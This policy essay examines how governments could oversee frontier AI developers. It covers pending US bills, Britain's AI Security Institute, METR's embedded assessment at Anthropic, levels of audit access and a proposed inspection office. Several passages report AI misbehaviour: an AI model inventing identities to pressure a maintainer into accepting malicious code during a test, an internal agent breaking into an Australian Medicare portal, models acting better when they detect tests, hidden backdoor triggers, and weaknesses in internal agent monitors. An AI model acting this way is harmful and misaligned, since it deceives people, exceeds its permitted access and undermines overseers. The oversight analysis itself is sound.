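An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws of this kind. It proposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 with bipartisan support, also aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill combined uniform national standards with independent audits and incident reporting.

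By December Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two new proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
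| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the access that Dutch inspectors have. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff started using it, covering a period that Europe's rules mostly leave out. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

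Inspectors who work inside a company every day learn where to look and whom to ask, but they may come to see problems as its staff do. Independent organisations keep more distance, although a tester that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) weighs the same choice in its comments on another proposal, which assumed that a new industry of private assessors would do the testing. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. But a rule that models must pass an assessment is effective only if the testers can keep up with every release. The proposal relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, which would need enough staff and tools to do this.

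Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's timetable its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and none of the bills is law. After *Slaughter*, the head of any such regulator would have little job security.

The White House has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had already signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such a promise can bring auditors in quickly, but it does not settle what a company must show them.

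Individual members of Congress have also found requests for information insufficient. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies replied with some information, but Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither reply met the standard the members had asked for. A committee could issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

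### What Britain's AI Security Institute can see

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. AISI has more technical expertise than almost any office described so far, but it has no statutory powers, so it relies on developers to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have let it test models before release and try to defeat the safeguards against misuse.

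*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the limits of this arrangement. A company does not have to give AISI a new model before releasing it, disclose an incident, or act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, current company representatives and AISI. It found ten gaps in British rules, including weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of any power to halt a release.

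In September another parliamentary committee had called for an AI Bill. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises its proposals. Some uses of AI would be illegal, and other high-risk uses would need prior approval. A single independent body, set up by statute, would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. British regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks.

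The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), adds that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often smaller and less able to find a fault. For example, a council that buys a tool for detecting benefit fraud may be unable to check what the developer tested. This is a good reason to give an overseer access to suppliers, as the Clearview case also suggested.

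Companies might talk less freely to AISI if it became a regulator with the power to punish them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to protect both companies' cooperation and AISI's access to talent. It also notes that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain, as the EU does. How well that worked would depend on how much each company valued the British market.

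### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough known case of voluntary access was at Anthropic in 2026. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI does a growing share of the work of developing new models, progress could become too fast for companies and governments to manage the risks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and test results. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

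The data also covered unreleased Anthropic models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and a forecast for a future model, according to METR, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) A regulator that looked only at products on sale would have missed much of this data.

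METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines a model's results on many standard tests into a single score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

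METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

If progress continued at twice the earlier pace, the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect would bring as much improvement as three years used to. But higher scores on well-specified tasks may not mean equal gains on other work, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

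Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it was not false.

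Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report in a review published in May. It said the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. For instance, a staff survey had too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

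Other evaluations that developers agreed to have found faults. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. During a test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

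### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research. Readers therefore cannot check how METR weighed the evidence, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

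METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than redacting without saying so, and similar to what California requires when developers redact their own documents. But the company under examination made the final decision about publication, a power that Britain's intelligence agencies do not have over their commissioner's reports.

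Anthropic also controlled part of the inquiry, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this. Unlike Britain's commissioner in the Foreign Office dispute, it had no legal power to insist on the check.

METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Few people have the skills for these assessments, and the companies they examine are likely to want to hire them, which would make a Scottish-style bar on recent employees harder to apply in this field.

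Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for evaluators as an alternative, because they can examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. In October it announced that METR's team would have access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

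For the METR assessment, Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Removing it serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but there is also a safety argument for doing so, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds it up could increase the danger. This argument is much stronger for a technical method than for a summary measure of how fast the company is moving, and outsiders cannot tell how much of each Anthropic removed.

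Commercial sensitivity is also an argument against publication rather than all disclosure. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, repeating that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up competitors' progress. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

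Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that MPs needed the evidence to judge the risks to the country. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks from a committee that normally works in public. A small office with secure premises and a legal duty of confidentiality would address that concern better, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors already handle far more dangerous secrets.

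In the United States, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company for the full version. Europe's AI Office might be able to demand some of the same evidence, but only if it needed it to check Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act. California could expect a summary, written by Anthropic, of any assessment the company had made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

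## What an oversight office for advanced AI would need

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already promised to do. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge. No regulator could enforce the pledge. A statutory office could insist on access, and the offices described so far have most of the powers it would need, but some features of AI call for changes.

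### How AI developers differ from surveillance agencies

A parliament can write an intelligence agency's duties into law and set its budget. It has much less control over a *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), especially one based abroad. Often its main source of influence is the power to restrict access to its market.

AI systems also change between inspections. A developer can relax a filter or connect a model to a new tool without altering the model itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and warn that it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Inspectors may examine a company's best-known product while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a company could deliberately evade oversight by winning approval for one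 model and releasing another, or by secretly using a model in its own offices.

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary work, whereas a database of intercepted messages holds the same files whether or not an inspector is looking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Another is that some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every AI agent it runs. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a test of the finished model cannot reveal what an earlier version did.

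### Levels of access to a model

With *black-box* access, inspectors can only send a model inputs and study the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why this misses problems. One reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Suppose someone has hidden a trigger in a model that makes it drop its safeguards when an input contains a particular sequence of five words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows their tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

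A tester also cannot tell which part of the system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses to help someone break into a server, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. If it comes from the filter, company staff who use the model without that filter might get the help.

*White-box* access lets inspectors examine a model's weights and its activations, the values it computes while working on a particular input. They can calculate which changes to the input would push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also *fine-tune* the model, that is, train it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An inspector who repeats such an experiment learns what a thief could do with stolen weights. *Grey-box* access gives inspectors some of the model's internal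 information.

Casper and colleagues also recommend *outside-the-box* access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Inspectors can use these to spot shortcuts taken during development and work out where to look for faults.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests as the minimum because they examine the actual system, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk of leaks than deeper access. The paper also argues that their results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. That no longer holds if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so inspectors also need records of real use.

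| What inspectors can reach | What it can reveal | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Dangerous abilities that ordinary tests bring out | Hidden triggers, and abilities that take skill to draw out |
| The model's internal workings | Abilities that survive beneath the safety training | How the company uses the model |
| Training and computing records | Problems in the data, and large training runs that the company did not mention | What the model did afterwards |
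| Logs of internal use | How agents behave in real work | Anything the company did not log |
| Staff, in private interviews | Gaps between policy and practice | What staff do not know or choose to hide |

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far outsiders can rely on them. At the first of their four levels, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. At the second, they spend months rerunning some of the company's tests, checking its computing records and interviewing staff. At the third, they stay for years and may examine anything. The fourth level uses unannounced visits and records that show any tampering, and is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

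In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers. They thought the third very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic probably came closest to the second. But second-level auditors assume that the company is not deceiving them, and a statutory office should not start from that assumption, given MI5's false assurances about Agent X and the Australian officials' answers about Robodebt. The law should give the office the right to look anywhere from the beginning, even if it needs years to develop the tools to use that right fully.

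### Inspectors on the premises

Inspectors can do much of this work in a secure room at the developer's offices, so the model's weights never leave the company's computers. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could use what it saw to prepare its models for later ones.

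The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations *resident inspectors* full time at power plants, where they can see daily operations and hear of problems quickly. The commission limits how long each inspector stays at one plant, which reduces the risk that the inspector will grow too close to the plant's staff.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that treats the commission as a possible model for AI. It also notes differences, including that it is hard to see how an AI system works and that safety goals may be unclear. A reactor inspector can compare a pressure reading with a set limit, but no such limit exists for how often an AI agent may ignore an instruction. A resident inspector at an AI developer would therefore have to rely more on judgement and on visiting specialists.

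Developers have started to allow a private version of such inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which outsiders get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. The paper calls for such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. A statutory inspector would have a legal right to the access, and a power to issue binding orders would make the findings harder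 to ignore.

Resident inspectors could also hold the regular private interviews that might have made it safer for MI5's staff to speak up. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing power. An employee who reports a developer may risk losing valuable shares as well as a job, so a bounty could matter more here than in an intelligence agency. The office should pay only after inspectors confirm a claim, since the money could also attract false ones.

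### A specification under the eight questions

1. Whose conduct does the office cover? It should cover every frontier developer that sells in the country, and all of that developer's models, including those that only its own staff use. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would extend to internal use, and the EU already makes its rules a condition of selling there. The office also needs access to any supplier that holds the only full record of what a system did, as Clearview did in Canada.

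2. What may it see? Dutch inspectors provide the standard: direct access to all relevant systems, and answers under oath if necessary. The office, rather than the company, should decide what is relevant. A duty to assist like Australia's would make staff hand over documents that inspectors did not know to request. If a company refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an *adverse inference*, much as a financial auditor may decline to approve a company's accounts after it withholds records.

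3. What must the developer report unasked? It should send a short notice within 72 hours, the period in New York's law, and a fuller report within 15 days, California's normal deadline. The clock should start when anyone at the company first suspects an incident, so that a long internal inquiry cannot postpone it. The Australian government has accepted a review's advice that developers should report when someone hacks their systems or when the systems act in ways they were not built to, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. Developers should also report safety test results, changes to safeguards and major new internal uses, because British police chiefs knew for more than a year about bias that their regulator had never heard of.

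4. Can it stop anything? CTIVD's power to end an operation in progress is a good model, with a quick appeal to a court. Most of a developer's work should go ahead without permission. Prior approval makes sense for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps in British rules. Prior approval also makes sense before a company connects an agent without its usual safeguards to the open internet, since Dutch agencies need it before they hack a computer. The office could approve the conditions for a whole series of tests at once. Inspectors would then check that the company was using the approved model and keeping to the conditions.

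5. Who controls publication? The office should, with a judge to settle disputes. A developer could ask for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, giving a reason for each cut. Every report should list what is missing and state whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR did, and a parliamentary committee able to hold secrets should receive the full text. This comes close to the "full editorial control" that more than 100 signatories demand for evaluators in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

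6. Who appoints and removes its head? The Scottish commissioner's single long term and protection by a two-thirds vote are worth copying, as is the bar on recent employees of the overseen bodies. The law should also require an acting appointment within a few weeks of a vacancy. In the United States, *Slaughter* makes this much security hard to combine with binding powers. Congress could instead give inspection and reporting to a body of its own, like the Comptroller General's office, and leave the orders to a regulator whose head the president can dismiss.

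7. Who pays? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. An AI office could do the same through a levy whose rate Parliament sets for several years at a time. The money should go into a common fund, so that a developer cannot choose its inspector or cut an inspector's pay after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues would likewise not let companies pay their own auditors at the third level.

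8. Does it have the skill? Congress allows American financial regulators to pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, and an AI office would need similar freedom to compete with developers for staff. It would also need enough computing power to run its own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Secondments could bring in current knowledge, but nobody on loan from a company should help to inspect it. Police Scotland's officer in the biometrics commissioner's office is a precedent to avoid.

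### Whether one office should also oversee the state

A single office could follow a model from its training to its use by a police force, and check whether anyone told the officers who relied on its results about a fault the developer had found in testing. It would also make better use of scarce experts. A supplier's mistakes would be less likely to fall into a gap between two overseers' responsibilities, as the mistakes of British telecommunications operators do.

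Overseeing an intelligence agency and inspecting an AI developer require different judgements. The agency's overseer must decide whether an intrusion on a particular person is necessary and proportionate, which is a legal question. The developer's inspector mainly asks whether the company's safeguards work. An office that did both might be reluctant to conclude that a police force should never have bought a model the office had passed as safe. A state that buys AI for its own spies could also press the office to be lenient with an important supplier.

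In countries that already have a strong surveillance overseer, a separate AI office that shares technical staff with it seems the better choice. The existing overseer would still decide on warrants and could ask the AI office to examine the developer's records. The law would have to let them exchange secret material, which the two Dutch bodies could not freely do under the 2017 Act. It should also name one of them to lead each kind of inquiry, so that an agency cannot turn one overseer away by pointing to the other, as happened in Germany. A small country without a specialist overseer might do better with one office with separate teams.

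### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in Parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information. The access happened during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's later apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so tests of a finished product would have come too late.

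The table compares these events with what the specification would have required.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | OpenAI needs prior approval to connect an agent without its usual safeguards to the open internet, and keeps a log of what the agent does |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | A first notice is due to the office and Services Australia by 15 August at the latest |
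| 27 August | No report yet | The fuller report is due |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | The office has had almost four weeks to investigate |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check | A duty officer reads every notice on arrival |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | The office has told both in August |

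According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings. Separate deadlines for a first notice and a full report would have removed this reason for waiting.

The delay also left a security flaw open. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach. Stanciuc reported that Tony Burke, the cyber security minister, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit such flaws from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

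The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious cyber activity, did not suit a new kind of incident. An office whose main job was AI would have had more reason to recognize the email's significance.

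A reporting deadline could not have helped in the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A targeted search of the logs would have worked much better than random inspection. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs. If ten runs in every billion had involved a break-in, an inspector who read 10,000 runs at random would have had about one chance in 10,000 of finding one. A program could instead list every run in which an agent contacted a government website, then pick out those in which it also sent commands to the server. Developers could run such searches all the time, while resident inspectors tested whether the searches caught known cases.

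Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. A resident inspector could check whether the monitoring works.

After the first notice, the office could have obtained the complete log of the run and compared it with Services Australia's server records, as Canada's privacy commissioner compared the two counts of Clearview searches. This would have given the public better evidence about patients' records than OpenAI's own review. Inspectors could also have asked who had allowed the agent to run without the usual safeguards, and looked for other breaches. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

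At that point the office could have ordered OpenAI to keep similar agents off the open internet until it had limited which sites they could reach. Preventing the original breach would have required prior approval, with a condition such as a list of permitted sites. Even then, inspectors would have had to make sure the agent could not get round the list.

An Australian office would have had trouble enforcing any of this in California. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October, and that Altman did not attend. Australia could threaten to exclude the company's products or end its government contracts, but a threat that severe is hard to use over one missing log. Australia would do better to have an agreement under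 which an American regulator, if Congress creates one, would seize logs and question staff at Australia's request.

Australia has adopted some of the design. The rapid review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a set time. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and promised a regulator that can impose large fines, and duties to report incidents promptly and let outside experts test models. Kwon had already said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting, according to Xinhua. The parliamentary committee wants independent experts inside leading developers. It also wants developers to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give the security agencies early access to those models. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027.

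### Objections to the office

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. An office with access to every leading company would be an attractive target for spies, and an inspector could carry one company's ideas to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors, but an office would still add to the total risk. To limit that added risk, the office should never hold copies of a model's weights, and separate teams should inspect competing companies. Developers also need a quick way to challenge a request before a judge, because some requests that look harmless could let an outsider reconstruct part of a model.

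A regulator that recruits its experts from the companies it inspects risks capture by the industry. Fixed postings, waiting periods and a levy reduce that risk, but resident inspectors would still spend their days among people whose respect they want, so a visiting team should repeat some of their checks. The office could also lose its independence to a political movement. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members include many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. A private evaluator cannot easily settle a dispute about its motives. The head of a public office would have a broader claim to trust if the appointment needed votes from both government and opposition.

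Requiring approval could slow useful work. The Dutch review board usually decides within a week, but an occasional delay of several weeks could do harm if the model would help hospitals or software companies find security flaws before criminals do. This is a good reason to keep the list of steps that need approval short and to give the office a deadline. If the office misses the deadline for a test inside the company, the test could go ahead under standard conditions. Weights should not be released without the office's approval, even after the deadline, because a later order could not bring the copies back.

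Developers might already have to report a single incident to a data protection regulator, a cyber security agency and the EU's AI Office, each with its own form and deadline. A new oversight office would add to this duplication unless the law let a developer send it one notice to pass on to the others. Inspections could also be duplicated across borders, and no company can host a resident team from every country in which it sells. Allied governments could agree on a joint team, as states already accept inspectors from an international agency at their nuclear sites. Such an arrangement depends on governments trusting one another's inspectors, which China and the United States might not do.

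The cost seems manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the two deepest levels several million dollars a year for each company. At $5 million each, deep inspection of the five leading developers would cost $25 million a year, which is in the same range as IPCO's budget of £15.31 million. A fixed levy could burden a small developer, so the rate should depend on a company's size, and the office should concentrate on the most capable models.

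The hardest objection to answer is that an AI office could make a dangerous model look safe, much as Australia's Ombudsman made Robodebt look lawful. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a skilled and honest inspector may miss something important. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state its level of assurance and its assumptions, and that a finding be withdrawn automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This would tell careful readers how far to trust a report, but a company might advertise only that it had passed. The law could forbid companies to advertise the result, and the office must be free to say publicly that it does not know, as New Zealand's Inspector-General did in her first year.
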